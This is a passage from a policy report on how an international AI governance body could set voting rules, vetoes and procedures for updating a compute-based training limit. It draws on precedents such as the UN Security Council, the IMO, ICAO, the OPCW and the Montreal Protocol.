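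Suppose, as an invented example, that the external cost is E(1 − x) and the decision cost is Dx⁴, where x is the fraction of members who must agree. The decision cost is then small for low majorities and climbs steeply towards unanimity. The sum of the two is smallest when x is the cube root of E/(4D), or at unanimity if E is more than four times D. If E and D are equal, the best majority is 63 percent. It rises to 91 percent if being outvoted becomes three times as harmful, and falls to 50 percent if the decision cost doubles instead. Other curves would give different numbers, but the direction of change would usually be the same.

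There are reasons for both low and high voting thresholds in AI governance. The technology changes quickly, so a council that takes two years to agree on a safety test loses a lot by waiting. But a binding limit on training could make a leading state lose its advantage over a rival, and few governments would let a bare majority impose one.

Buchanan and Tullock also had in mind a state that can make its citizens obey. A city can collect a tax from residents who voted against it, but an international body usually depends on outvoted members to carry out the decision. Maggi and Morelli (2006), in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, model organizations in which nobody can force a country to comply, and find that unanimity is the best rule across a wide range of conditions. Majority voting does better in their model when members tend to want the same things, and when the organization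 makes many decisions, so that a country that loses today expects to win soon. A standards body could make decisions often enough to meet the second condition, unlike a body that sets one training limit every few years.

The treaty must also specify whether the required majority is of all members or only of the votes cast, a choice that decided the vote to remove José Bustani.

### Measuring voting power

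A member's share of the votes is a poor guide to its influence. If three members have 49, 49 and 2 votes and a decision needs 51, any two of them can pass it, so the member with 2 votes has as much influence as either of the others. The most widely used alternative measure is the Shapley–Shubik index, which Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik introduced in 1954.

The n members of an organization can join the supporters of a proposal one at a time in n! different orders. In each order, the member whose votes bring the total up to the required number, the quota, is "pivotal". A member's index is the fraction of these orders in which it is pivotal. For member i, this is the sum of s!(n − s − 1)!/n! over every losing group S that would win if i joined it, where s is the number of members in S. The indices of all members add up to 1.

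A hypothetical organization has one member with 45 votes and six with 9 each, 99 in all. These proportions are close to those of ITER, the international fusion project, where members' votes follow their contributions and Europe has about 45 percent. If members add their votes in random order, the large member is equally likely to be in any of the seven places. It is pivotal when its votes complete the simple majority of 50. This doesn't happen if it comes first, because 45 votes are not enough, or if it comes last, because the six small members already have 54. It is pivotal in the other five places, so its index is 5/7.

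At a two-thirds quota of 66, the large member can reach the quota only if at least three small members come before it, because 45 + 27 is 72 while 45 + 18 is 63. It is pivotal in the fourth through seventh places, so its index is 4/7. The same reasoning gives the rest of the table. The last column shows the fraction of the 128 combinations of yes and no votes in which a proposal passes.

| Quota (of 99) | Index of the large member | Index of each small member | Small members needed to block without the large one | Combinations that pass |
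|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5/7 (0.71) | 0.05 | 6 | 50% |
| 66 | 4/7 (0.57) | 0.07 | 4 | 33% |
| 85 | 2/7 (0.29) | 0.12 | 2 | 5% |
| 99 | 1/7 (0.14) | 0.14 | 1 | 1% |

Raising the quota from 50 in the first row to 66 in the second gives the large member a veto, because the six small members' 54 votes are no longer enough to outvote it. Its index still falls, because four small members can now block a decision, where previously all six had to refuse. The indices always add up to 1, so the large member loses whatever the small members gain. A government that asks for a higher threshold to protect itself therefore also protects the other members.

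The index has serious limitations. Because members' shares of power always add up to the same total, it doesn't show that an organization requiring unanimity almost never acts. It treats every order in which members could join a coalition as equally likely, although close allies usually vote together and rivals seldom do. It also leaves out who drafts the proposals, who funds the budget, and who could leave and do well alone. It is most useful for catching mistakes in a voting scheme before anyone signs it, and it can't predict who will win a particular argument.

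### Vetoes

The UN Security Council has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten that the General Assembly elects for two years. A substantive decision needs nine votes, and any permanent member can block it by voting against it. By long-standing practice, a permanent member's abstention does not block a decision. According to Forethought, the veto exists because the permanent members insisted on it, and the threshold is high because the other states wanted proposals to need several elected members' votes as well.

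An elected member is pivotal only if it comes ninth and all five permanent members come before it, so its index is about 0.002. Each permanent member's index is 0.196, roughly a hundred times as high. By this measure, the ten elected members together have less than 2 percent of the power, although any seven of them can block a decision by refusing to support it.

Defenders of the veto argue that an organization that ordered action against a great power might start a war or lose it as a member. But the veto also means that the Council can do very little when permanent members disagree, as they did for most of the Cold War. A permanent member can also use its veto to protect its allies. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions or force, so a permanent member can veto such measures against itself.

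Unanimity gives every member a veto. Consensus, which means nobody formally objects, has much the same effect. Blake and Payton (2015) recount in *Balancing design objectives* how Turkey blocked NATO's operational planning over Libya in March 2011 because France wanted political control of the campaign to stay outside the alliance. According to Gould (2016), consensus is becoming more common in international organizations. She notes that democratic governments like to negotiate out of sight, and consensus leaves no record of how each state would have voted.

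Formal voting rules matter even in bodies that rarely vote. The IMF's executive board decides mostly by consensus, but its directors know how many votes each of them has, so a director who would lose a formal vote has little reason to hold out.

### Separate chambers and double majorities

A veto protects a single state. To protect a group's interest, founders can give the group its own chamber and require each chamber to consent to a decision.

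The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the deep seabed beyond national waters, has a 36-member Council with four chambers. The first consists of four major consumers of the minerals, the second of the four largest investors in seabed mining, and the third of four major exporters that mine the same minerals on land. The developing states among the other members form the fourth. If the Council can't reach consensus, a substantive decision needs the support of two-thirds of the members voting, and it fails if a majority in any chamber opposes it. Three states in a four-member chamber can stop a decision that the other 33 want.

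These chambers date from a 1994 agreement that rewrote parts of the Law of the Sea Convention. Braeuninger and Koenig (2000) describe the industrialized states' opposition to the convention's original design for the Authority, and Wolfrum (1995), in *The Decision-Making Process According to Sec. 3 of the Annex*, considers these changes necessary to win wider acceptance. The United States has still not joined, even though the agreement reserved a Council seat for it. Forethought attributes this to the lack of weighted voting, though American opponents of the convention have also had other objections.

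Bräuninger's *When Simple Voting Doesn't Work* argues that chambers help when states disagree about several things at once. A majority vote may then never settle, because another majority can always form behind a different package. Chambers reduce the number of disputes that members have to bargain over. In his model, each chamber settles its internal disagreements by majority, and two chambers then bargain along a single line between their positions, or three across a plane. He used the estimated preferences of 150 states to predict the Seabed Council's decisions from 1996 to 2002 under four voting rules. The model predicted that decisions under separate chambers would be more likely to be stable and to have the support of the states on which the regime depended. He did not compare these predictions with the Council's actual decisions. The result also depends on groups having distinct and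 lasting interests, and he thinks a single chamber may work better without them.

A double majority counts the same votes in two ways, so nobody has to sort states into groups. The Global Environment Facility, which finances environmental projects in developing countries, began as a pilot programme in the World Bank, where donors have most of the votes. Since the facility was restructured in 1994, its council has aimed for consensus. If it holds a formal vote, a decision needs the support of 60 percent of the participating states and of states that provide 60 percent of the contributions. Neither donors nor recipients can spend the money if most of the other group objects. The Council of the European Union usually needs 55 percent of its members, representing 65 percent of the EU's population.

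### Different rules for different decisions

Buchanan and Tullock's reasoning implies that an organization should require different majorities for different decisions, because the harm of being outvoted varies. They would require near unanimity before a government may change established property rights, and much less for ordinary public services. International organizations already vary their majorities in this way. The IMF requires 70 percent of the votes for investment decisions and 85 percent for a change in quotas. The World Trade Organization requires a two-thirds majority to admit a new member and three-quarters to excuse a member from an obligation. ITER weights its members' votes but requires unanimity for the budget and the choice of Director-General.

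If different kinds of decision need different majorities, members will argue about which category a decision belongs to. In the Security Council, procedural questions need nine votes and no permanent member can veto them. But the permanent members have claimed the right to veto the preliminary question of whether a matter is procedural, which lets them block first the classification and then the decision itself. Members of an AI council could have the same dispute over whether a revised test is a technical update or a new limit. The treaty should list the decisions in each category and let a simple majority settle doubtful cases. Otherwise, the highest threshold will end up applying to decisions it was not meant for.

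### What happens when no majority forms

Usually, if a proposal fails, nothing changes, so a high threshold protects the status quo. Keeping the status quo may be a reasonable default for a new tax, but it is a poor one for an inspection, because the state under suspicion needs only enough allies to prevent the required majority.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member state, and the inspection goes ahead unless the 41-member executive council votes within 12 hours to stop it. The council may do so only if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Stopping an inspection takes three-quarters of all the council's members, or 31 votes, and neither the state requesting the inspection nor the state to be inspected takes part in the decision. If the council instead had to approve each inspection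 by its normal two-thirds majority, 14 members could stop one by withholding their votes.

No state had requested a challenge inspection by the mid-2020s, so nobody knows how well the rule would work. Governments may fear that an inspection that found nothing would embarrass them, or that the accused state would retaliate by requesting an inspection of them. A favourable default helps only if someone is willing to start the procedure, and a director-general with secure tenure might be more willing than a foreign ministry.

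The World Trade Organization has used a reversed default far more often. Under its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, adopting a report on a trade dispute required consensus, so the losing state could block it. Since 1995 rejecting a report has required consensus instead, so the winner can prevent rejection. For more than two decades this made adoption almost automatic. But appointing judges to the WTO's Appellate Body still required consensus, and the United States blocked new appointments. Since December 2019 the body has had too few judges to hear appeals. Members can't adopt a report while an appeal is pending, so a losing state can stall it indefinitely by appealing. Reversing the default at one step is not enough if a single member can still block another step that the decision depends on.

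Reversed defaults can also favour the industry that a body regulates. In the Seabed Authority, if the legal and technical commission recommends a company's plan of work, the Council can reject it only by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in every chamber. If the Council does not decide within a set period, normally 60 days, the plan counts as approved. An AI treaty that let a developer proceed unless the council objected would leave worried states to gather the votes for an objection.

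### Which rules states choose, and how the rules perform

Blake and Payton collected the original voting rules of 266 organizations founded between 1944 and 2005. About 44 percent started with majority voting, 35 percent with unanimity and 18 percent with weighted votes. The rest had no fixed rule.

In their model, an organization that is neither a security nor an economic body has about an even chance of choosing unanimity if it has five founding members, about a one-in-four chance with 15, and almost no chance with more than 40. Dealing with security raises the probability of unanimity by 48 percentage points. The probability of weighted votes rises by 76 points if the organization is a bank or fund, and by 8 points if the founders include a major power. How democratic the founding members were made no significant difference. *Democracy, Autocracy, and the Design of International Organizations*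 (Tallberg and Vikberg, 2025) does find that the mix of democracies and autocracies affects an organization's overall design, but only in general-purpose organizations.

These patterns conflict for an AI verification body, which would tend towards unanimity as a security organization but towards majority voting as a body with a hundred or more members. Blake and Payton recorded only the rule that each organization's highest organ used for ordinary business when the organization was founded. The data therefore don't cover executive councils, where an AI body would probably make its hardest decisions. They also don't measure how well the rules worked after founders agreed to them.

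Political scientists counted the decisions that 30 organizations adopted each year between 1980 and 2011, and compared each organization with its own past. Where states had given up more of their vetoes, the number of decisions grew more in the long run. For example, after the Lisbon Treaty extended majority voting in the EU in 2009, the EU adopted about 120 more decisions in 2011 than in 2010, close to what the statistical model predicted. Giving more authority to independent bodies was associated with fewer decisions. Majority voting also made it more useful to let companies and campaign groups take part, perhaps because a single state could no longer block what they contributed.

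Counting decisions treats important and trivial ones alike, and the link with majority voting isn't statistically significant in some versions of the analysis. Still, the link is consistent with a survey summarized by Forethought, in which people who worked in international organizations thought consensus rules made the organizations worse at solving problems. It also fits Lall's comparison of the two food agencies in Rome, where the one that nearly always decided by consensus performed worse. The evidence that vetoes slow organizations down is fairly good. There is much less evidence on whether states obey majority decisions they opposed, which an AI body would need them to do.

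### Voting in an AI body

The case for weighting votes by computing power is that the states with the most compute have the most to lose from a limit, and that a limit without them would achieve little. *Inducing Cooperation through Weighted Voting and Veto Power* (Macé and Treibich, 2021) finds that when groups cooperate only voluntarily, the efficient rule gives each group votes in proportion to its stake, but that a group with little reason to join may need more than its share, or even a veto if nobody can enforce the decisions. Compute weights would also give a state some reason to declare its data centres, because hidden ones would earn no votes.

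If votes were weighted by compute, a state would gain votes by building more of what the body is trying to limit. Members would dispute whether an American company's data centre in the Gulf counts as American, and the weights might be out of date within a year. Voting power, as measured by the index, can also differ greatly from vote share. Suppose that one state has 60 percent of the compute, a second has 20 percent and ten others have 2 percent each. At a simple majority, the first state decides everything. At a quota of 67 percent, its index is 0.71 and the second state's is under 0.08, because the ten small states can usually replace the second. The second state would have little reason to join. At 85 percent, the second state gains a veto and the two have the same index, about 0.45, despite their very different numbers of votes. If founders set a high threshold, compute shares may therefore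 make little difference between the two largest members.

Weighting votes by contribution is more promising for a joint laboratory. Intelsat gave votes according to investment, and states accept this more readily when they are paying for something they will use. Forethought tentatively considers weighted voting feasible among Western allies, and notes that Britain and the Netherlands joined the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank with only about 3 and 1 percent of the votes. Giving votes in return for money looks much worse for an inspectorate, because a member could buy influence over its own inspections.

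The case for equal votes is stronger where the body deals with risks that cross borders. A model that helps someone design a pathogen endangers people in countries that have never trained a model, and those people have as good a claim to a say as the developer's government. An AI body would also need the cooperation of states that host data centres or make chips. But if 100 states have one vote each, the two leading AI powers together have 2 percent of the votes. They would probably stay out, or insist that the plenary only make recommendations.

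A veto for the two leading powers, currently the United States and China, would meet that objection. Neither could be outvoted by the other's allies, and no binding limit could pass if one of them had already decided to ignore it. Two vetoes also leave other members far more influence than the Security Council's five do. In a 25-member council where a decision needs 17 votes, including those of both powers, each power has a voting-power index of 0.30, and the other 23 members share the remaining 0.40.

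The same veto would let either power block a tighter limit after a serious accident in one of its own laboratories, or protect a friendly state's developer. The two could also keep a weak limit that suited them both, even if the other members objected. And if the treaty names the two powers, they may keep the veto after others have overtaken them, as the victors of 1945 have under the UN Charter. A veto that expired after ten years unless the members renewed it would avoid this, although the two powers would probably resist it.

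Much of the veto's damage comes from applying it too widely. The table shows one way to limit it in a 25-member council where both powers have permanent seats.

| Decision | Majority | If no majority forms |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping an inspection that the director-general has ordered | 18 of 24 members; the state under inspection does not vote | The inspection goes ahead |
| Extending an emergency pause | 13 of 24 members; the developer's home state does not vote | The pause ends after 72 hours |
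| Adopting or updating a technical standard | 15 of 25 members, which must also have 60 percent of the compute-weighted votes; no state may have more than 30 percent | The old standard stays in force |
| Setting or changing a binding limit on training | 17 of 25 members, including both leading powers | The existing limit stays in force |

With the 30 percent cap, neither power can block a standard alone, though they could do so together. If founders prefer chambers and put only these two states in one of them, requiring every chamber to approve a decision by majority would give each state a veto, because one vote out of two is not a majority. Under the Seabed Authority's wording, a decision fails only if a majority in a chamber opposes it, so neither state could block a decision alone.

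Both powers keep a full veto over binding limits, so the limit they accept at the founding may last a long time. If the treaty starts without a limit, either power can block one from being added later. The founders should therefore agree on an initial limit before they grant the veto, while each power still needs the other's signature.

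## How far the body may change the rules it administers

Any initial limit will soon be out of date, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computing. The founders must therefore decide how much discretion to give the body, meaning the power to change or extend the substance of its rules without a new treaty.

Klabbers and Morich (2024), in *Institutional Governance Mechanisms of Contemporary Regulatory Treaties*, contrast extradition treaties, which matter only when a case comes up, with "regulatory" treaties on fast-moving subjects, which need constant adaptation. At first, states can often agree only on broad principles, so they create a standing forum to work out the details. An AI treaty would be regulatory. Existing organizations change their rules in several ways. The slowest can take a decade, while the fastest requires only a single vote.

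### Amendments that states must ratify

In the classic procedure, the members adopt a change to the treaty and governments then ratify it one by one, often after a vote in parliament. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) recently used it to add four seats to its Council. The operative sentence replaces the word "thirty-six" with "forty" (UK government, 2022). States signed the protocol on 6 October 2016, and it needed 128 ratifications, two-thirds of the membership at the time. The hundredth arrived in August 2024, by ICAO's count. Ecuador deposited the last one required on 12 June 2026, according to ICAO, nine years and eight months after the signing. Members filled the new seats that November, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia Wins Seat On Expanded UN Aviation Council With 133 Votes*.

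The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has had similar delays in amending its own founding treaty. i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions* records that amendments the members adopted in 1993 took effect in 2002, and that a further set from December 2021 had not taken effect by July 2026.

Opposition probably explains little of this delay, since few parliaments hurry to ratify a change in the size of an aviation council. Slow ratification is acceptable for changes to organs and voting rules, which seldom need urgent change and which a temporary majority should not be able to rewrite. It is much too slow for rules that depend on the state of the technology.

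### A new protocol beside the old treaty

States that want to go further can write an optional protocol and leave the original treaty as it is. The IAEA did this after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Part of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a site the agency already visited, but its inspectors had mostly been checking the material that Iraq declared.

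From 1993 the agency's staff drew up stronger measures and divided them by legal basis. They thought existing agreements allowed some of these, such as taking environmental samples in places inspectors could already enter, and the Board endorsed those in 1995. Other measures, including access to places with no declared nuclear material, needed new consent from each state. The Board approved a model text for these, the Additional Protocol, in May 1997, six years after the discovery.

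More than 140 states have since brought an Additional Protocol into force. But a protocol binds only the states that join it, and those with something to hide have the most reason to stay out. Iran signed one in 2003 and applied it voluntarily for two periods, the second ending in 2021, but never ratified it. An AI body could reasonably use protocols for extra cooperation, such as sharing incident reports, but it should have its basic inspection powers from the start, because the states it most needs to inspect may refuse to add them later.

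### Tacit acceptance in shipping

The IMO found a way to avoid waiting for ratifications. According to IMO's *Conventions*, states adopted amendments to the 1960 convention on safety at sea six times between 1966 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances to take effect. In 1974 they adopted a new convention that incorporated all the amendments and allowed most of its technical annexes to be changed by tacit acceptance, under which an amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough states object first. Amendments now usually take effect within 18 to 24 months.

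The IMO's convention on pollution from ships, known as MARPOL, uses the same method. IMO describes the steps for its Annex VI, on air pollution, which has 108 parties:

1. Two-thirds of the parties present and voting adopt the amendment.
2. The parties then have at least ten months to object. The amendment fails if a third of them object, or if the objectors' fleets make up half of world tonnage.
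3. Otherwise it takes effect six months later for every party that has not formally objected.

The procedure counts silence as acceptance. With 108 parties, 36 must object to stop an amendment by number alone. If amendments instead needed acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, 72 governments would have to accept each one, and 37 could block it by doing nothing.

The IMO's Net-Zero Framework, which would set a fuel standard for ships and charge those that exceed it, has strained this arrangement. The responsible committee approved a draft in April 2025 and met again in October to consider adopting it. Several delegations then proposed requiring explicit acceptance, which CIMAC, an association of engine makers, describes as acceptance by two-thirds of the parties with at least half of world tonnage. BIMCO's *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), a shipowners'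 account, explains that the draft's fixed dates assumed entry into force 16 months after adoption, so explicit acceptance might have made some duties retroactive. The committee did not vote on the procedure but adjourned for a year, by 57 votes to 49 according to the lawyers Lamart, Nicholls and Campbell.

Opponents also argued that a treaty on pollution could not be used to collect money. The IMO's legal division had advised that it could, if the parties so decided. But in November 2026 several delegations still thought any mandatory contribution fell outside Annex VI, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026). Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that the members approved a weaker text in December. They again put off adopting it, and talks are to continue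 in 2027, according to World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026).

Tacit acceptance still works for ordinary business. In spring 2026 the same committee adopted an amendment to the same annex to limit emissions in the North-East Atlantic, as DNV's *IMO MEPC 84* reports. But the procedure only shortens the stage after adoption. Adoption still requires the two-thirds vote, and states that dislike a proposal will question whether the fast procedure applies to it. An AI treaty should therefore list what tacit acceptance covers and require members to settle any dispute about the procedure before they debate the proposal.

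### Aviation standards with notified differences

ICAO lets its council write the rules and lets each state depart from them openly. It manages more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices in 19 annexes to its constituent treaty, the Chicago Convention. ICAO estimates that a new one typically takes about two years from proposal to adoption.

EU documents on the legislative websites EU Monitor and Parlementaire Monitor describe how ICAO adopts and amends its annexes. Two-thirds of the ICAO Council must vote for an annex or amendment. It then takes effect within three months, or a longer period that the Council chooses, unless a majority of member states disapprove. With 193 members, 97 would have to disapprove in writing. An unsigned guide, IMIBO's *ICAO Amendment Process*, reports that this has never happened, which is plausible given how many states would have to object.

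A state that cannot comply with an ICAO standard, or prefers a different rule, must immediately notify ICAO of the difference, according to EU Monitor. ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices* says this duty does not extend to recommended practices. Departing from a standard can still be expensive, because other states may close their airspace to airlines from a country that falls too far short of the standards.

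This method would suit AI standards for testing or incident reporting, provided that members attach similar consequences to departures. It would not suit a ceiling on dangerous training, because announcing a breach does not reduce the danger to neighbouring states.

### Montreal Protocol adjustments

The parties to the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) can change the limits on chemicals that the protocol already controls, and the change binds every party, including those that voted against it and still object. They base these "adjustments" on scientific assessments that the protocol requires. The secretariat circulates a proposal at least six months before the parties meet to consider it. The parties must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the adjustment, provided that they include a majority of the developing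 countries and a majority of the others. The adjustment normally takes effect six months after official notice.

The original text required support from parties that accounted for at least half of total consumption of the controlled chemicals, much as an AI treaty might weight votes by computing power. A 1990 amendment, whose wording the UN Environment Programme publishes, replaced that condition with the two separate majorities required today.

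The original Montreal Protocol required states to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the parties agreed to eliminate them by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to the start of 1996 for developed countries. UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists decisions from seven meetings between 1990 and 2018. One set of adjustments, adopted on 7 December 1995, came into force for all parties on 5 August 1996, according to a United Nations notice (1996).

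The parties to the Montreal Protocol can vote to change how fast states cut a listed chemical, but adding a new chemical takes an amendment that states must ratify. States therefore knew from the start which industries a vote could affect. In Kigali in 2016, the parties agreed to add hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced some of the banned substances. That amendment came into force in 2019, but only for states that had ratified it, which the United States did in 2022. An AI treaty could likewise let members adjust a training limit by vote but require ratification before they regulate something else, such as the sale of chips.

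### Technical rules made by delegation

Founders can also state a rule's purpose in the treaty and leave the numerical threshold to experts. IAEA safeguards agreements aim at the timely detection of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material, but do not specify the quantity. The agency set it at 8 kilograms for plutonium, on expert advice. It did not need governments to ratify that figure and would not need them to ratify a change.

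A body that has the power to change a rule may not use it. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses 8 kilograms as the approximate amount of plutonium needed for a bomb, although the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 and critics have argued since the 1990s that a skilled designer needs much less. The figure has not changed, partly because a lower one would require more inspections. An AI secretariat that could tighten a limit would face the same temptation to leave it alone, since each tightening would bring more developers under supervision and more complaints from governments. The treaty should require the staff to review the limit on fixed dates and publish their reasons, even when they recommend no change.

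Members may prefer to keep a check on the experts. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a technical change to the lists of controlled chemicals takes effect without a vote of the plenary if the executive council recommends it and no state objects within 90 days. If a state objects, the plenary decides. Even this shortened procedure can be slow. States first changed the lists after the nerve-agent attack in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. The plenary approved adding Novichok agents in November 2019, and the new lists came into force in June 2020, more than two years after the attack.

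### Interpretation and implied powers

The quickest change leaves the text of the treaty alone. Members or staff decide that it already allows what they want to do.

The OPCW's member states widened its mandate by vote in 2018. Its inspectors could establish whether someone had used chemical weapons in Syria, but had no standing mandate to name the attacker. A joint team with the United Nations had named attackers until Russia vetoed its renewal in the Security Council in late 2017. In June 2018 a British-led group proposed giving the OPCW that task at a special session of its plenary, which voted 82 to 24 to have the secretariat identify those responsible for attacks in Syria. The secretariat's new team issued its first report in April 2020 and blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in March 2017.

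Russia, Syria, Iran and others called the decision unlawful. They argued that the convention gave the staff no such power, that assigning blame belonged to the Security Council, and that the majority had amended the convention by an ordinary vote. A formal amendment was not feasible, because a single negative vote at an amendment conference defeats it. Supporters replied that the convention requires the plenary to promote its object and purpose, and that a ban has little effect if nobody may identify who violated it.

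No court ruled on the dispute, but two opinions of the International Court of Justice suggest how one might have approached it. The first followed the 1948 murder in Jerusalem of Folke Bernadotte, a United Nations mediator. The UN Charter did not mention a right to claim compensation for harm to UN staff, but in its 1949 *Reparation* opinion the Court held that the UN had this right. It reasoned that an organization has the powers its treaty confers "by necessary implication as being essential to the performance of its duties".

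In 1996 the Court ruled on the limits of implied powers. The World Health Organization (WHO) had asked whether a state's use of nuclear weapons would break international law, and the Court refused to answer, by eleven votes to three. It reasoned that states give each organization a particular field, and that the organization's implied powers must stay within that field. The WHO could deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons, but those effects were the same whether or not their use was lawful, so it did not need to know the law to do its job. On the same day the Court answered a similar question from the UN General Assembly, which has a much broader remit.

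The OPCW's supporters seem to have had the better case under these opinions, because naming the user of a chemical weapon is far closer to the organization's work than the law of war is to public health. Opponents could still reasonably argue that the power was not "essential", since the OPCW had worked for two decades without it. An AI body with a duty to verify training limits could probably infer a right to ask cloud companies for records of large computing jobs, but hardly a right to regulate military uses of AI. If founders want the body to name violators, they should write that into the treaty, because a power won by a contested vote gives the accused state an excuse not to cooperate.

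### A training limit that loosens every year

Suppose a treaty forbids training runs above a compute threshold, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP), because its founders believe a dangerous capability requires more compute than that. Researchers then find better algorithms and training data, so the same capability takes less compute. If the compute required falls by a factor of r each year, an unchanged limit that was right at first is too loose by a factor of r^t after t years.

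The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024, from results on language models since 2012, that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, which is nearly a three-fold fall each year. Another estimate puts the yearly fall at six-fold. If the fall is three-fold a year, a compute limit left unchanged is too loose by a factor of 1.7 after six months, 9 after two years and about 59,000 after ten. If it is six-fold, the limit is too loose by a factor of 2.4 after six months and 36 after two years.

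Epoch's 95 percent range for the halving time runs from 5 to 14 months, so after two years the factor could be as low as 3 or as high as 28. The rate is hard to estimate partly because researchers infer it from models that differ in many ways at once. Some improvements help large training runs more than small ones, so there is no single rate. A count of training operations also leaves out what developers gain by letting a finished model compute for longer on each question.

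The table applies both rates to the time each route took or would take. The comparison is rough because the times cover different stages.

| Route | Time | Too loose at 3-fold a year | Too loose at 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratified amendment (ICAO's Council, signature to entry into force) | 9 years 8 months | 42,000 times | 34 million times |
| New protocol (IAEA, discovery in Iraq to model text) | About 6 years | 730 times | 47,000 times |
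| Tacit acceptance (IMO, usual time to entry into force) | 18–24 months | 5–9 times | 15–36 times |
| Council standard (ICAO, proposal to adoption) | About 2 years | 9 times | 36 times |
| Adjustment (Montreal Protocol, minimum notice and delay) | 1 year | 3 times | 6 times |
| Delegated act (EU AI Act, period for objections) | 3–6 months | 1.3–1.7 times | 1.6–2.4 times |

The last row refers to the European Commission's power under the EU's AI Act of 2024. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission must amend this threshold when necessary to keep up with changes in technology, such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. It does so by a "delegated act", a rule it makes under powers granted by the EU's legislators, the European Parliament and the Council of the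 EU. Each legislator has three months to object and can extend the period by another three. The Commission's power lasts five years and renews automatically unless either legislator opposes this, and either can revoke it at any time.

An international body could copy much of this, but not all of it. The EU has courts that can annul a delegated act and a legislature that can take the power back. A threshold set too high or too low would also do less harm in the EU than in an international ban on larger training runs, so the ban would need a more accurate number. In the EU, the developer of a model above the threshold takes on extra duties, such as safety evaluations and incident reports, but may argue that the model does not belong in the category. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

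Even a perfectly updated compute limit could eventually become unenforceable. If the treaty began at 10^25 FLOP and the three-fold trend lasted ten years, the equivalent limit would be about 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP. One modern data-centre chip, at a realistic 4 × 10^14 operations a second, could perform that many operations in about five days, and no inspectorate could watch every such chip. The trend may well slow before then, but the body should have some discretion over what it measures as well as over the number. For example, founders could let it add tests of finished models by a larger majority than it needs to lower the limit.

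### Safeguards against misuse of the power

A bound on the size of each change is probably the best protection for members. The treaty could say that the limit falls three-fold every year, and let the body choose a different rate between, say, two-fold and six-fold. States would then consent to the whole range when they sign. If the requirement really fell six-fold a year and the body never reacted, the limit would be too loose by a factor of 4 after two years, whereas a fixed limit would be too loose by a factor of 36. If the requirement fell at the slowest rate in Epoch's range, about 1.8-fold a year, the limit would be too strict by a factor of 2.7 after two years. An overly strict limit would be costly for developers, and members should be able to correct it quickly.

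Opt-outs make the body's discretion to change rules easier to accept, but like notified differences, they suit reporting standards much better than a training limit. In July 2025 the United States used an opt-out to reject amendments to the International Health Regulations, the WHO's rules on the spread of disease. The amendments took effect for other states that September.

It is safer to put an expiry date on the body's power to change rules, as the EU does, than on the rules themselves, because members can then stop further changes without undoing earlier ones. Members have to reconsider a rule that lapses after two years, but if a tightened limit lapses, the old one returns, and by then it is looser in effect than when the body replaced it.

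Routine updates proposed by the staff should take effect unless a majority of the council rejects them within perhaps 60 days. Challenge inspections of chemical sites have a similar default, going ahead unless they are voted down. Large or unusual changes should still require the council to vote in favor.

Judges can stop a body from claiming powers it never had, but they are often slow. The WHO asked its question about nuclear weapons in May 1993 and received its answer in July 1996. At the three-fold rate, a training limit would have become more than 30 times too loose over those 38 months. A small standing panel with a two-month deadline would be more useful, provided the new limit applies while the panel deliberates. The panel should check whether the body followed the procedure and stayed within its bounds, and leave the technical estimate to the experts unless they had no reasonable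 basis for it.

A state's last protection against rule changes it cannot accept is to withdraw. Under the Montreal Protocol, a state may leave with one year's notice once four years have passed since it took on the first limits. A similar notice period would suit an AI treaty if the limits and inspections continued throughout the year, because the other members would need time to respond. Too short a period would let a state leave to start a forbidden training run. If states could never leave, the most cautious governments might not join.

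### Whether states would join such a body

Many governments will object that no state should join an organization that can rewrite its members' obligations. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Will Stick With the IMO* (2026) reported that in February 2026, during the fight over shipping, an American official warned that the IMO's future was under threat if it adopted decisions without "explicit acceptance". The objection is also democratic, because citizens can fairly complain if a rule that their parliament never saw closes a laboratory or raises prices. Klabbers and Morich observe that states like conferences of the parties partly because formal organizations may bring closer control by national parliaments and courts.

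States still join such bodies. Every member of the United Nations is a party to the Montreal Protocol, whose adjustments bind states that voted against them, and ICAO has 193 members. Koremenos and colleagues would expect this, because a government unsure how a rule will work out has reason to prefer one it can later revise.

These precedents have limits. Few companies made CFCs, and substitutes appeared fairly quickly. The protocol also restricted trade with states that stayed out and paid for much of the transition in poorer countries. No government thought its military position depended on refrigerants, but the leading AI powers may well think theirs depends on advanced models. The shipping dispute also suggests that states are much more willing to let a body adjust the requirements of an existing agreement than to let it use the same procedure to make a new one. They tolerated tacit acceptance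 for decades while it was used to change technical requirements, but resisted strongly when others tried to use it to impose a charge on emissions.

The two leading powers would probably demand a veto over any binding limit. If the treaty contains only a fixed number, either power can weaken the limit by blocking every update. The treaty can reduce this problem by setting a schedule that lowers the number each year, because the schedule continues when the members disagree and a veto can only stop departures from it. Each power would know before signing how strict the limit could become, and its parliament could vote on the entire schedule.

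## Who pays and what control the money brings

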